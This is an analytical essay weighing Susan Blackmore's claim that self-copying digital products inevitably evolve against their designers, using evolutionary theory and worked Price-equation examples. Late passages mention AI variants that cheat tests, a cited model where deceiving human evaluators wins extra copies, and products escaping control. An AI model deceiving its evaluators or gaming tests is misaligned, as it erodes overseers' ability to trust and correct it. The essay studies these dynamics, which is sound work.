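# Do Self-Copying Digital Products Inevitably Evolve for Their Own Benefit Rather Than Their Designers'?

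## What exactly is claimed, and what does it assume about evolution?

Self-copying digital products are programs, files and AI models that computers reproduce, often with changes. People have long argued about whose ends these products come to serve once people stop deciding which versions to copy. In *Temes* (2010), the psychologist Susan Blackmore proposed that computers were beginning to take over the three processes evolution needs: copying information, varying it, and selecting which versions to copy again. In *Gene and Meme* (2024), she wrote that evolution must follow wherever these processes run together, and that the resulting digital information spreads for its own benefit, not that of the people who built the machines. She considers this information a third replicator, after genes and human culture, and thinks it is too late to stop it.

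"Own benefit" here means only whatever raises the rate at which a thing leaves copies of itself. A chain letter that frightens readers into forwarding it benefits from their fright in this sense, though it has no wishes or awareness.

People who discuss this idea often conflate three claims. The weakest is that digital products *can* evolve for their own spread, regardless of what their designers wanted, and one well-documented case would prove it. A stronger claim is that they *tend* to, which would take a mechanism that works in many settings, or a count of cases. The strongest claim, Blackmore's, is that they *inevitably* do, whatever their designers want or arrange. A single arrangement that preserved the designers' goals through many generations of copying, despite competition, would refute it. The rest of this report is about whether the inevitability claim holds, which evidence for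 the two weaker claims does not settle.

The worry is older than the computer. In an 1863 newspaper letter, Samuel Butler warned that humans were creating their own successors. By 1872, according to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he feared that machines would evolve into parasites on their designers. George Dyson's 1997 book *Darwin Among the Machines*, named after Butler's letter, extended the idea to networked computers.

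### The three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: members of a population differ from one another (variation), those differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents (heredity). Lewontin first defined heredity as a resemblance in fitness itself, but his later versions require only that the trait be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why the weaker condition is enough. If tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the population becomes taller, even if height makes no difference to reproduction afterwards.

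The list does not specify a material or a mechanism of inheritance, so genes, habits and computer files all qualify if they meet the conditions. It also does not require scarcity. Lewontin pointed out that two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other.

He also described an experiment without organisms, in which Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and some of the mutant molecules multiplied faster than the original. One of them resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, this mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant's advantage therefore depended on a chemical that the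 experimenters had added.

### A small example

Suppose a network of computers copies a program that sorts photographs into folders. It copies in rounds, and the new copies replace the old. Each copy of variant A leaves two new copies per round, while each copy of variant B, which is shorter and travels faster, leaves three. The network starts with 90 copies of A and 10 of B.

| Round | Copies of A | Copies of B | B's share |
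|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 180 | 30 | 14% |
| 2 | 360 | 90 | 20% |
| 3 | 720 | 270 | 27% |
| 4 | 1,440 | 810 | 36% |
| 5 | 2,880 | 2,430 | 46% |
| 6 | 5,760 | 7,290 | 56% |

By the tenth round B makes up more than 86 per cent of the population, even though nobody preferred it. The ratio of B to A grows by half each round, as it would for bacteria or RNA.

Fitness is the number of viable copies or descendants that a variant leaves, compared with its rivals. The textbook measure, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, divides a variant's output by the population's average. By this measure, B's fitness falls from 1.43 in the first round to 1.17 in the seventh, not because the program has changed but because most of its rivals are by then other copies of B.

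Now suppose that B is shorter because it lacks the warning that appears before the program deletes a duplicate picture, and that the designer cared about this warning more than anything else. The table stays the same. Designer value, meaning how well a product does what its makers want, affects the calculation only if it affects the number of copies, for example because users remove the version that loses their photographs or the designer refuses to distribute it.

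### How far "must" is justified

Blackmore's first premise is that evolution must follow when information undergoes copying, variation and selection. Lewontin came close to saying the same, and later called his three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient", in a passage that *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes. But there are exceptions. Suppose that in the photograph program, a recurrent error turns one in three of B's copies into A, so that B's copy fidelity (the share of copies identical to their parent) is two thirds. B still leaves three offspring to A's two, and most of them still resemble it, but its share now falls from 10 per cent to 9.5 and then to 9.1.

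Godfrey-Smith describes a similar case, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Brandon, where the trait is wealth. The rich have more children and wealth runs in families, but children end up just enough poorer than their parents that the distribution of wealth stays the same across generations, even though all three conditions hold. The Price equation splits evolutionary change into a part due to selection and a part due to biased inheritance.

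Exact cancellation of this kind is presumably rare, and Godfrey-Smith keeps the three conditions as a useful approximation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) says that where the conditions hold, evolution by natural selection can occur but need not. This weakens the inevitability claim without refuting it, since populations of copied programs will usually still change. The three conditions don't specify the direction of that change.

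Chance also affects which variants spread. Drift is random change in traits that selection neither favours nor penalises. If some copies of the photograph program have a blue icon and others a green one, and the colour has no effect on copying, the share of blue will rise and fall at random. Chance can also eliminate a variant that selection favours. Suppose a disk with room for 100 programs holds one B and 99 copies of A. After one round of copying there are 3 Bs and 198 As. If the computer then deletes 101 programs at random, all three Bs vanish about one time in eight.

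A useless trait can also spread because the programs that have it also have a useful one. If the first B had happened to have a blue icon, blue icons would have spread through the network too. For Godfrey-Smith, a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait help cause the differences in reproduction. So an unwanted trait becoming common among programs is not evidence that they have evolved for their own spread until someone shows that the trait led to more copying.

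### Replicators and vehicles

The talk of benefit comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who asked in the 1970s what lasts through evolution. Bodies die, but the information in genes passes down the generations. Dawkins used the word "replicator" for anything that plays this part, meaning anything that leaves copies and whose own nature affects how many it leaves. Replicators build or travel in "vehicles", which help them multiply by interacting with the world. A gene is a replicator, and the animal that carries it is a vehicle. The philosopher David Hull preferred the word "interactor" because "vehicle" sounds too passive for something that lives and competes.

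Replicators can spread at the expense of the vehicle that houses them. Lewontin gives two examples from fungi, whose cells can contain normal and abnormal versions of the same internal structures. In one mutant of the mould *Neurospora*, abnormal mitochondria (the parts of the cell that supply its energy) take over, apparently because they suppress the replication of the normal ones. In a mutant of *Aspergillus*, the abnormal particles also make more copies of themselves than the normal ones do, but a fungus that contains only abnormal particles dies, and the mixture settles at a balance. Selection among particles favours the mutant, but selection among whole organisms favours the normal type and so limits the mutant's spread.

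Language models are the most discussed candidates among today's digital products. They learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine its responses. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it exactly. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller body of material and produces an altered descendant. In Dawkins's terms, the weights look like the replicator, and the running assistant that wins or loses customers looks like the vehicle.

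The claim does not depend entirely on how well digital products fit the definition of a replicator, because evolution by natural selection does not need replicators in the strict sense. It is enough that parents and offspring are more alike than two randomly chosen members of different generations. This matters because Blackmore's case grew out of memetics, the attempt to treat pieces of culture as replicators, which researchers have largely abandoned, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Their reasons for abandoning it do not refute the digital claim, since computers copy files far more faithfully than people copy songs, and even sloppy copying would be enough for evolution.

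### Who sets the selection criterion?

In artificial selection a breeder decides which animals or plants reproduce, while in natural selection this depends on their circumstances. The two are easily confused. In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray imagined boats that could breed, so that an owner's improvements to the rig or the rudder would pass to the offspring. He wrote that the "best sorts would be chosen for each particular use" until the first boat had given rise to skiffs and sloops, and he called the whole process natural selection, even though people do the choosing in his story. Godfrey-Smith argues that the difference has no theoretical importance within biology, since the same three conditions cover both. For a designer, however, the difference is crucial, because the selection criterion (the rule or circumstance that governs which variants leave copies) determines what the product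 will become good at.

In algorithmic selection, a program rather than a person selects which digital variants to copy further. The term covers three quite different situations.

In the simplest case, the program applies a criterion that people chose, which we can call a *chosen criterion*. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each against a stated goal, and fills the next round with altered copies of the best. An engineer who wants a light, strong bridge writes a formula for weight and strength, then lets the program run through thousands of generations without anyone looking at the individual designs. As in dog breeding, people decide which traits are selected, but the process is much faster.

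A program can also select by a *borrowed criterion*, one that people chose for another purpose. For example, a company builds a spam filter to keep junk out of its customers' inboxes. Because senders reuse the wording that gets through, the filter also selects among junk messages, and after enough rounds the surviving spam reads like ordinary mail. Someone wrote the filter's rule, but didn't intend it to determine how spam would change.

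Other cases have an *unchosen criterion*. A computer worm keeps copying itself from machine to machine after its author loses interest in it. If its copies vary, those that find more unprotected computers leave more descendants. No one set this criterion, which arises from the state of the network.

A product can pass from one situation to another. For example, a developer may score a model for accuracy and release it. If a download site then ranks it by popularity, popularity begins to influence which version other people copy and modify.

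Blackmore does not draw these distinctions. When a reader of *Temes* doubted that digital information was a third replicator, she replied that machines were beginning to vary and select it. Her examples were search engines, some anti-spam processes, free-roaming bots, and worms and viruses that their creators had abandoned. Search engines and spam filters use borrowed criteria, while abandoned viruses are selected by an unchosen one. None of her examples is a clear case of a chosen criterion, where designers set the test for their own product and it still evolves away from their interests. The claim that this happens inevitably has to cover that case too.

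## Why does Blackmore think a third replicator will serve itself?

Blackmore argues from a precedent. She thinks human culture once slipped out of the control of genes, and that digital information is now slipping out of people's control in the same way. She worked this out in *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose* (2010), a chapter she submitted in 2007, and presented it in a TED lecture, *Memes and "temes"* (2008). Her own list of talks and texts, *Tremes*, adds an article in *New Scientist* in August 2009 and a debate in *The New York Times* a year later. Put together, the argument has six steps:

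1. Wherever information undergoes copying, variation and selection, evolution must follow.
2. Genes built bodies that carried them, and one of these bodies, an early human, became able to imitate.
3. Imitation copied a new kind of information (sounds, skills, habits) and so began a second evolutionary process. Its products spread whether or not they helped human genes.
4. Human culture produced machines, and computers are now starting to copy, vary and select digital information themselves.
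5. A third evolutionary process is therefore beginning, and its products will spread whether or not they help people.
6. People started this process but cannot control it, and turn out to be a stepping stone from one replicator to the next.

Blackmore told the TED audience that "must" was her favourite word in the theory. Exceptions to that "must", such as inheritance biased enough to cancel selection, are probably too rare to weaken her argument much. Her argument depends far more on the inference that if machines do the selecting, products will spread regardless of people.

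### The precedent in human culture

A meme, as Dawkins defined the word in 1976, is anything that people copy from one another, such as a tune, a recipe or a fashion in clothes. One of Blackmore's examples in the lecture is the folded end of a hotel toilet roll, which she had also found in a tent at a jungle camp in Assam. People copy the fold when they see it, although it is of no use to anyone, and Blackmore means only this when she calls memes selfish.

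Her wording often suggests more than that. Neuroanthropology's *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008) objected that she gave memes a personality with drives and desires, and quoted her remark that temes "use us" to get more computers. Zuckerman's *ted2008 memes and temes* (2008), whose summary of the lecture Blackmore praised, also describes temes as wanting to make more of themselves. The argument can be made without this language. Digital information multiplies, people build more computers to hold it, and the extra computers make room for more copies.

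In Blackmore's account, the first imitators copied useful skills such as lighting fires, but they couldn't copy selectively, so they also copied face paint and feathers in the hair. As culture grew, people whose brains were better at imitating did better, so brains became larger, a process she calls memetic drive. This happened even though the human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy for 2 per cent of its weight and makes childbirth dangerous. She thinks language began as a parasite in the same way, and that people later adapted to it. Most theorists instead think large brains and language evolved because they helped human genes.

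Her 2024 chapter offers more direct evidence that memes can spread against people's interests. Birth control works against the copying of genes, yet it has spread widely. Blackmore describes research by Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry on the European witch persecutions, in which courts executed an estimated forty to fifty thousand people. In the German city of Trier, the trials were slow and expensive, the persecutors made no money from them, and whole communities suffered. Hofhuis and Boudry concluded that beliefs about witches had spread without much benefit to anyone. If they are right, ideas can spread while harming the people who pass them on, though this research doesn't show how often that happens.

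The biologists Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson wrote in 1981 that natural selection acts on genes to "keep culture on a leash". They meant that evolution has shaped human minds to pick up culture that helps genes. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, whose theory of cultural evolution is probably the closest to Blackmore's, accept the leash but add that the dog is big and clever. Blackmore rejects the comparison to a dog and its owner, and instead compares genes and memes to a host and its parasite. A host and a parasite can adapt to each other, and in *Dangerous Memes* Blackmore allows that a species and its culture might settle into a stable partnership that benefits both and lasts indefinitely. So even on her own account, the relationship doesn't have to end badly for the host.

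If Lumsden and Wilson are right, the precedent favours the designers, since genes, the older replicator, have kept culture within bounds. If Blackmore is right, culture has escaped the control of genes, which gives one case of a newer replicator escaping an older one. Even then, genes are a poor comparison for designers, because they can tighten their control only through many generations of births and deaths, whereas an engineer who dislikes what a ranking program promotes can rewrite it in an afternoon.

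### When does digital information stop being culture?

Blackmore spent years treating websites and gadgets as ordinary memes. She later admitted that she had felt intuitively that they were something new but had no logical reason to think so. She eventually decided that a third replicator exists only when machines do all the copying, varying and selecting. Printing presses copied texts, but people still decided which texts to print. A car factory makes thousands of cars from one design, and makes more if they sell. This makes the cars vehicles in Dawkins's sense, but a car can't copy or select anything.

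Blackmore's main example of a computer selecting information is the search engine. In her 2010 essay, she says that every query produces a new combination of pages, which an algorithm selects using earlier searches and the links between pages. This shows a machine selecting, but it is a weak example of evolution because people wrote most of the pages, and a list of results normally disappears after someone reads it, without being copied. Web pages are a better example. Ilya Nosyrev, a commenter on the essay, noted that some pages reach the top of the results because of their structure and keyword placement, even though they are irrelevant to the search. If other people or programs then copy the trick, the ranking rule has begun to influence what they write.

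Other commenters doubted that temes were a separate category. Hans-Cees Speel thought institutions already got out of control in much the same way, so he saw no third layer. Nosyrev asked why stone tools, cars and books didn't count. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted a stricter definition, and thought most of the internet was just human culture in digital form. Blackmore replied to all three on 1 September 2010, in the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Temes* (2010). She said institutions, axes and books are still memes because people vary and select them. She offered two definitions of a teme: information that machines copy, vary and select, or the replicator involved when machines do this with digital information.

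The two definitions give different answers for Winfield's own robots. His laboratory in Bristol had built small robots that imitated one another's movements imperfectly and chose which of them to repeat, so that behaviours passed down through several rounds of imitation. These behaviours are temes by the first definition but not by the second, since movements and sounds aren't digital. (Winfield reassured readers that the batteries lasted about an hour and a half.)

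Blackmore conceded in the essay that people still did most of the varying and selecting, and said she was putting her case in its strongest form to provoke debate. In the comments she guessed that the amount of information machines really copied, varied and selected was tiny but growing, and asked whether any expert could measure it.

Her later statements don't all agree. In the summary of a 2014 talk, *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, she wrote that she did not know whether any information yet went through all three steps without people. She added that, by definition, nobody would know if it did, except through its use of energy and computing power. This can't be right, because biologists study bacteria, which evolve without human help. A process that runs without people may be hard to find among the world's data, but it isn't undetectable by definition.

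By 2018 she sounded more confident. In her abstract for a lecture in Melbourne, *Memes and Tremes* (2018), she says that a third replicator is already emerging. Nguyen-Robertson goes further in a report on the lecture for the Royal Society of Victoria, also titled *Memes and Tremes*, and writes that machine copying, variation and selection already happen without humans. His examples are programs at Amazon and Google that tailor advertisements to each user, and Facebook chatbots that developed their own language. Neither is strong evidence of lost control. Companies run advertising software to sell things, and will presumably change it if it stops doing so. Someone switched the chatbots off, according to the same report.

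Blackmore returned to the subject in *The new evolution* (*New Scientist*, 2023). In the 2024 chapter, she treats the growth of artificial intelligence and of systems that communicate without human intervention as signs that digital information is becoming independent of people. She gives no example of an AI product evolving against its makers' wishes.

### Does the argument need memes?

Many researchers who accept that culture evolves deny that it consists of replicators. Richerson and Boyd argue that people copy too inaccurately, and with too many biases, for the term to apply. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that much of culture spreads by people producing it afresh from what they know. If each person in a chain copies the previous person's drawing, a random scribble degenerates, but a slightly crooked five-pointed star drifts back towards a regular one, because everyone already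 knows what a star looks like.

Blackmore replies that perfect copying would leave no variation for selection to act on, and that genes have had about four billion years to become accurate while memes have had a few million at most. On the star, she cites Dawkins's view that recognising a familiar shape is one way copying becomes more accurate. She follows Boudry in saying that existing knowledge may help a listener decode a message, but that if the message is new to the listener, something has still passed from one person to the other.

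These objections barely apply to digital files, because computers copy them so faithfully, but they weaken the precedent. If culture is not a replicator with interests separate from those of genes, Blackmore loses her only example of a new replicator that serves itself rather than the one that gave rise to it.

John Wilkins, a former meme enthusiast, raised another objection in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), a reply to the *New Scientist* article on his blog Evolving Thoughts. He recalled seeing isolated DNA sit in a test tube without copying anything. DNA needs a cell, an environment and a process of development before anything reproduces. Wilkins therefore prefers the philosopher James Griesemer's term "reproducers", meaning physical things that produce offspring resembling them. He agrees that if people make reproducers, these will evolve, but he doesn't see this as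 a momentous third stage in the history of life, because every new species is also a new kind of thing that evolves.

Blackmore partly anticipates Wilkins in her chapter, where she says that replicators evolve together with the machinery that copies them. But his emphasis on the whole system draws attention to who owns the machinery. In her notes on the lecture, *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*, Blackmore says that temes still need people, and people would become redundant only if the machines could reproduce themselves. Until then, the owners of the computers can refuse to make copies.

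### The missing premise

Even if culture is a replicator and machines copy, vary and select information without help, it doesn't follow that the products will spread regardless of what their designers want. For that, the machines must also select by a criterion that is independent of the designers' wishes. *The selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Lewontin's conditions as a bare minimum for natural selection, which leaves room for very different kinds of evolution.

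When an engineer uses a genetic algorithm to breed bridge designs, the designs are temes by either of Blackmore's 2010 definitions, but the engineer's scoring formula determines which ones are copied. The 2024 chapter mentions genetic algorithms as a sign that culture is learning to exploit random variation, but doesn't discuss who chooses the scoring formula. It also says that being beneficial is one way a meme can survive, and nothing in the argument rules this out for digital products.

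A commenter called Nullius nearly raised this problem in 2010, asking what environment selects between temes and where the selection pressures come from. Blackmore replied to most people in the discussion but not to Nullius. Another commenter, Naomi Most, suggested usefulness, parasitism and symbiosis as possible criteria and asked whether there were others. If temes are selected partly for their usefulness to people, human wishes still influence the process.

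Blackmore comes closest to supplying the premise in her reply to David Ellis, who had written happily about digging through search results and Wikipedia. She told him that he was still choosing the information, and that the crucial step would come when artificial systems did similar digging "for their own purposes". She thought this might already be happening unnoticed, but offered no evidence. By 2024 she had made independence from human control part of the definition of a treme. Tremes therefore escape their designers by definition, but this doesn't show that any tremes exist or that every self-copying product must become one.

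"Independent" is also ambiguous. A spam filter runs without anyone watching it, but its owner chose the criterion for blocking mail and can change it. Blackmore's examples mostly show this limited independence, while her conclusion requires a criterion that no one sets or corrects.

The precedent supports Blackmore's argument better than she shows. People choose what to copy partly based on evolved desires, which she says include amusement, sex and food. The desire for sex generally led to more copies of human genes until contraception let people satisfy it without having children. A selection criterion can therefore stop serving its purpose when new options appear, and this could also happen when a designer selects products by a score or by the number of clicks. This is a good reason to expect that products can drift away from their designers' goals, and perhaps often do. To prove that they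 must, Blackmore has to show that designers who notice the drift can't correct it.

### Control from the inside

Blackmore makes her main argument for this in a reply to a commenter called Jim, who thought that merging with technology would give people direct control over evolution. "You cannot gain control over a vast dynamic process from the inside," she wrote. She said that people affect biological evolution through genetic engineering and cloning but will never control it. In *Replicator Power* (2017) she goes further and denies that designers stand outside evolution at all. Someone writing a book recombines familiar words, discards most of the results and keeps a few, and she regards this as essentially the same process that designed eyes and wings. On this view, intelligence and planning are products of evolution and cannot direct it.

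This may well be true of digital evolution as a whole, which no single company or government controls. It is much less convincing as a claim about a particular product. A dog breeder also evolved and can't control the future of life on Earth. But he can still decide which puppies to breed from, and his preferences affect the dogs in the same way regardless of how he came to have them.

In *The Next Replicator*, Blackmore (2015) gives a different reason for pessimism. She argues that people cannot insist that machines look after them, because people want what the machines provide too much to protect their own independence. She compares humanity's future to that of the mitochondrion, a once free-living cell that became the power supply of the larger cell that absorbed it. She also says that both partners gained from the arrangement.

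This prediction about what people will choose doesn't follow from the evolutionary algorithm. People have given up some profitable or convenient technologies and kept others. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with the idea that products spread regardless of people. If users keep their phones for what the phones give them, then pleasing users still helps determine which products get copied.

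## Can a product evolve for its own benefit and still serve its designers?

Maize can barely reproduce without people because its husks hold the kernels so tightly. It covers so much farmland only because farmers sow it. Similarly, shepherds breed from the sheepdogs that work well. Maize and sheepdogs have both evolved for their own benefit, if that means having the traits that helped their ancestors multiply, and those traits are also the ones people wanted.

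Evolving "for its own benefit" can mean two things. In the trivial sense, everything that evolves by natural selection does this, including sheepdogs and tapeworms, because the variants that spread are by definition the ones that get copied more. In the substantive sense, a product gains copies by serving its designers less well, so variants that do less of what the designers want leave more descendants. This second sense would worry a designer, but it doesn't apply to maize or sheepdogs.

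Blackmore needs the substantive reading, but her premise that evolution must follow from copying, variation and selection supports only the trivial one. She counts helping people as one of many ways a meme can survive. She thinks the earliest memes probably survived only because they helped human genes, and that some religious teachings still help those genes by telling believers to have large families. If digital products can survive in the same way, a product can evolve for its own benefit and still serve its designers.

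### Who benefits?

In *The Evolution of Culture*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett approaches memes by asking who benefits. His example is an ant that climbs to the top of a blade of grass because a parasitic worm, the lancet fluke, has invaded its brain. The climb does nothing for the ant, but it makes a sheep more likely to swallow it, and the fluke needs to reach a sheep's gut to reproduce. Dennett argues that a benefit explains nothing until someone shows how it helps a replicator make more copies.

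Historians and anthropologists usually explain the spread of tools and customs by what people get out of them. For example, they might say Coca-Cola bottles are everywhere because people like Coke, or because advertisers persuaded them to buy it. Dennett accepts many such explanations but thinks they miss things that spread without helping anyone, so he treats the meme itself as the ultimate beneficiary. He presents this as a perspective for comparing explanations, not as a bold empirical claim, so adopting it doesn't imply that people lose out.

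He borrows three categories from biology. Parasites lower the fitness of their host, commensals make no difference to it, and mutualists raise the fitness of both partners. He expects to find all three among memes. The categories blend into one another, and no practical test can find the exact point where help becomes harm.

We can apply the same categories to software by replacing the host's fitness with designer value. A navigation program that spreads because it gives good directions is a mutualist. A short piece of useless code that programmers keep copying because nobody bothers to delete it is a commensal. A browser add-on that spreads by sending messages in its users' names, against the wishes of the company that wrote it, is a parasite.

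The answer depends on whose benefit we measure. A game that keeps people up all night may benefit its maker and harm its players, but this wouldn't show it had escaped its maker's control. Dennett makes a similar point about sugar. People grow and cook sweet things because they like them, yet he thinks the sweet tooth has probably harmed human genetic fitness considerably.

In *Memes*, Dennett (1998) compares some memes to domesticated animals. People value these memes, help them spread and understand fairly well how they spread. Arithmetic and writing are examples, because teachers carefully pass them on to each generation. Dennett compares other memes to rats, which thrive around people who try to get rid of them, and others to viruses.

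Like Godfrey-Smith, he sees no deep difference between breeding and natural selection, and he counts the short legs of dachshunds and the huge udders of Holstein cows as products of both. The number of horses rose and fell with their usefulness. Horses spread quickly among Native Americans after their introduction, then dwindled once cars arrived.

Designers can also use things that already spread. For his chorale cantatas, Bach wrote variations on hymn tunes that his audiences had been humming for generations. Dennett compares him to a breeder choosing stock. This gave the tunes another way to spread while producing the music Bach wanted.

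The blog post *Panmemetics?* (2019) quotes Boudry, who uses that word for Blackmore's version of the theory. He contrasts it with Dennett's later view that many memes first evolved blindly and people gradually domesticated them. In *Comment on Boudry* (2018), Dennett agreed with most of Boudry's essay but disliked the term because it seemed to exempt deliberately designed memes from natural selection. He thinks selection governs them just as it governs livestock and genetically modified crops.

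None of this shows how common each category is. HuffPost's *The Domesticated Human* presents an argument that parasites should dominate because people have far more chances to imitate than to have children, so memes can adapt to people faster than people can adapt to memes. The article doubts that this describes culture in general. Smoking fits the argument, but it has become less popular. Dennett adds that, other things being equal, less harmful variants will tend to replace a habit that harms the people who have it, because they reach more healthy hosts.

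Copying speed affects only how fast a population changes. The direction of change depends on whether the variants that leave the most copies are the ones the designers value. The argument from speed therefore doesn't show which way software will evolve, even though computers can copy it in seconds.

### The Price equation

The Price equation describes this relationship for a single round of copying. George Price, who devised it in the early 1970s, had worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he turned to evolutionary theory. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to songs. With designer value as the trait, it says:

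**change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + mean of (w × Δz) / mean w**

The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is a program's designer value, for example a score out of ten.
- w is the number of copies the program makes.
- Δz (delta z) is the average difference in value between the program's copies and the program itself. If the copies are one point worse, Δz is −1.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of copying and value. To calculate it, multiply w by z for each program, take the mean of the results, and subtract mean w times mean z. It is positive if the more valuable programs tend to make more copies, and negative if they tend to make fewer.

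The covariance term gives the effect of selection. The other term gives the effect of changes during copying. It multiplies each change by w because a fault matters more in a program that leaves many copies. Dividing by mean w turns the totals into a change per copy.

Suppose fifty programs have a value of 10 and fifty have a value of 4, so the mean is 7. Each value-10 program makes two copies and each value-4 program makes three, and the copies replace the originals. If w is the number of copies a program makes and z is its value, the mean of w × z is (20 + 12) / 2 = 16. Mean w is 2.5, and 2.5 × 7 = 17.5, so the covariance is 16 − 17.5 = −1.5. Dividing this by mean w gives a change of −0.6, so the mean value falls to 6.4. A direct count of the 100 programs worth 10 and 150 worth 4 gives the same mean.

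If the value-10 programs make three copies and the others two, the covariance is +1.5 and the mean rises to 7.6. If each copy of a value-10 program also loses one point, perhaps because the copying process drops a small feature, the mean of w × Δz is −1.5. This cancels the gain, so the mean stays at 7.0.

| Case | Copies per value-10 program | Copies per value-4 program | Effect of selection | Effect of copying errors | New mean |
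|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less valuable programs spread faster | 2 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 6.4 |
| More valuable programs spread faster | 3 | 2 | +0.6 | 0 | 7.6 |
| More valuable programs spread faster but lose a point | 3 | 2 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 7.0 |

The equation is true by definition, since it only rearranges the record of which programs left which copies, so some critics consider it empty. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) reports that van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to the footballers' joke that a team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to be told exactly that. The equation is useful here for a similar reason, because we can use it to identify what someone has to show to support the claim that designers must lose.

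*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) notes that the equation, in its most abstract form, lacks the information needed to follow evolution through several rounds. In the last case in the table, selection and copying errors cancel exactly for only one round. If the better programs still make three copies each and their descendants lose another point, the mean falls to about 6.8 in the next round and 6.3 in the one after. A claim about what must happen in the long run therefore needs further assumptions about how w, z and Δz change.

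### Two conditions for designers' goals to persist

The equation gives two conditions for designer value to persist. Products with more designer value must tend to be copied more, so that the covariance is positive, and copying errors must not lower average designer value by more than selection raises it. If every copy is exact, zero covariance is enough, because the average then stays the same. But random changes to working software are more likely to break it than to improve it, so when copying is imperfect, selection usually has to keep removing the damage.

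*Evolution of music by public choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which short digital audio loops mutated and combined with one another to produce offspring. Over 2,513 generations, 6,931 listeners rated the loops, and those with higher ratings were more likely to reproduce. The loops quickly became musical, with more pleasing chords and rhythms, but then progress slowed.

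The researchers used the Price equation to analyze the slowdown and attributed most of it to less faithful transmission. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* explains that the offspring had become too different from their parents to inherit their musical qualities intact. Mixing two loops may have separated elements that worked well together, or mutations may have become more likely to spoil the music. Either way, people's preferences still influenced which loops were copied. The researchers could also change the rates of mutation and mixing, which a dog breeder can't easily do.

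Nettle shows that inaccurate copying can even outweigh selection. He simulated 1,000 singers per generation for 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five members of the previous generation. In one version, selection favoured complicated songs because their singers had more prestige and attracted more learners. But the learners forgot some of the surprising parts and replaced them with more obvious ones, so the songs became simpler.

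In two other versions, the songs also became simpler, but for different reasons. In one, singers with simple songs attracted more learners. In the other, learners chose their teachers at random and simplified what they heard. The graphs of the songs' complexity looked almost identical in all three versions, so no one could identify the cause from the trend alone.

A digital product that gets steadily worse for its designers may just be deteriorating through copying errors. It would be evolving for its own benefit in the substantive sense only if there were a negative covariance between how useful its variants are to the designers and how many copies they make of themselves.

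Even a negative covariance doesn't immediately make a product a parasite. In the example, the programs are still useful after the mean falls from 7 to 6.4, and the mean can't fall below 4 unless new variants appear. Dennett's categories describe whether a product currently helps or harms its designers, while the covariance shows whether selection is making it more or less useful to them.

### What could turn the covariance negative?

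Anyone who claims that products inevitably evolve in ways that harm their designers must explain why the covariance has to turn negative whatever the designers do. The obvious possible explanations are flawed measures, competing selectors and escape from control.

Designers usually select for a measurable proxy for value, such as a test score or the number of sales, and the proxy can be flawed. Animal breeders have the same problem. Suppliers of laboratory mice bred them for early maturity and robustness over many generations, which unintentionally made them shorter-lived than wild mice. Dennett, who learned of this from Daniel Promislow, adds that researchers who later bred longer-lived mice probably did little more than reverse this effect.

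A flawed test can work well at first. Suppose we take the fifty value-10 programs that make three copies each and the fifty value-4 programs that make two, and add one program that cheats the test, making four copies although it is worth only 2 to the designers. All copies are exact. The mean value rises from just under 7 to 8.8 in six rounds, when the cheating program's copies make up only 9 per cent of the population. The mean then begins to fall. It is below its starting value by the twelfth round and about 3.1 by the twentieth. The test hasn't changed. The covariance between value and number of copies turned negative only because the cheats became common enough to outweigh the success of the good programs.

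This can happen whenever copying eventually produces a variant that scores well without being useful. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, finds a related result in a model where deceiving human evaluators brings extra copies. But a flawed measure doesn't necessarily lead to this outcome, because such a variant may never arise, or the designers may notice it in time and change the test.

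Designers are also rarely the only people who decide what gets copied, because users, shops and other programmers also choose. If we count the copies each group makes separately, the total covariance is the sum of the groups' covariances. Suppose a company makes two copies of each value-10 program and one of each value-4 program, while users make one copy of each value-10 program and three of each value-4 program. The company's choices contribute +1.5 to the covariance and the users' choices contribute −3, so the total is −1.5. The mean value falls from 7 to about 6.6, even though the company makes more copies of its higher-value programs.

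Skill doesn't free designers from this dependence. In 1955 the composer Leonard Bernstein described how he and a friend had tried to write a hit song by lowering their standards, and failed. Dennett uses the story to show that even an expert has to submit his work to an audience he doesn't control. (Bernstein succeeded a few years later with *West Side Story*.)

However, the number of selectors matters less than whether their preferences conflict with the designers', since other selectors may agree with the designers or care about different things. Physicists value E=mc² because it is true, but Dennett points out that most people who pass it on barely know what it means. The equation spreads on T-shirts for reasons that have little to do with physics, without harming the physics.

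If a product escapes its designers' control completely, it no longer gains copies by pleasing them. Anything it still does for them uses memory, time or network capacity, so a variant that stops doing it can copy itself faster. One example is the photograph program that spread faster because it lacked a warning. This is the closest argument to a general reason for the covariance to turn negative, because almost every useful function uses some resources.

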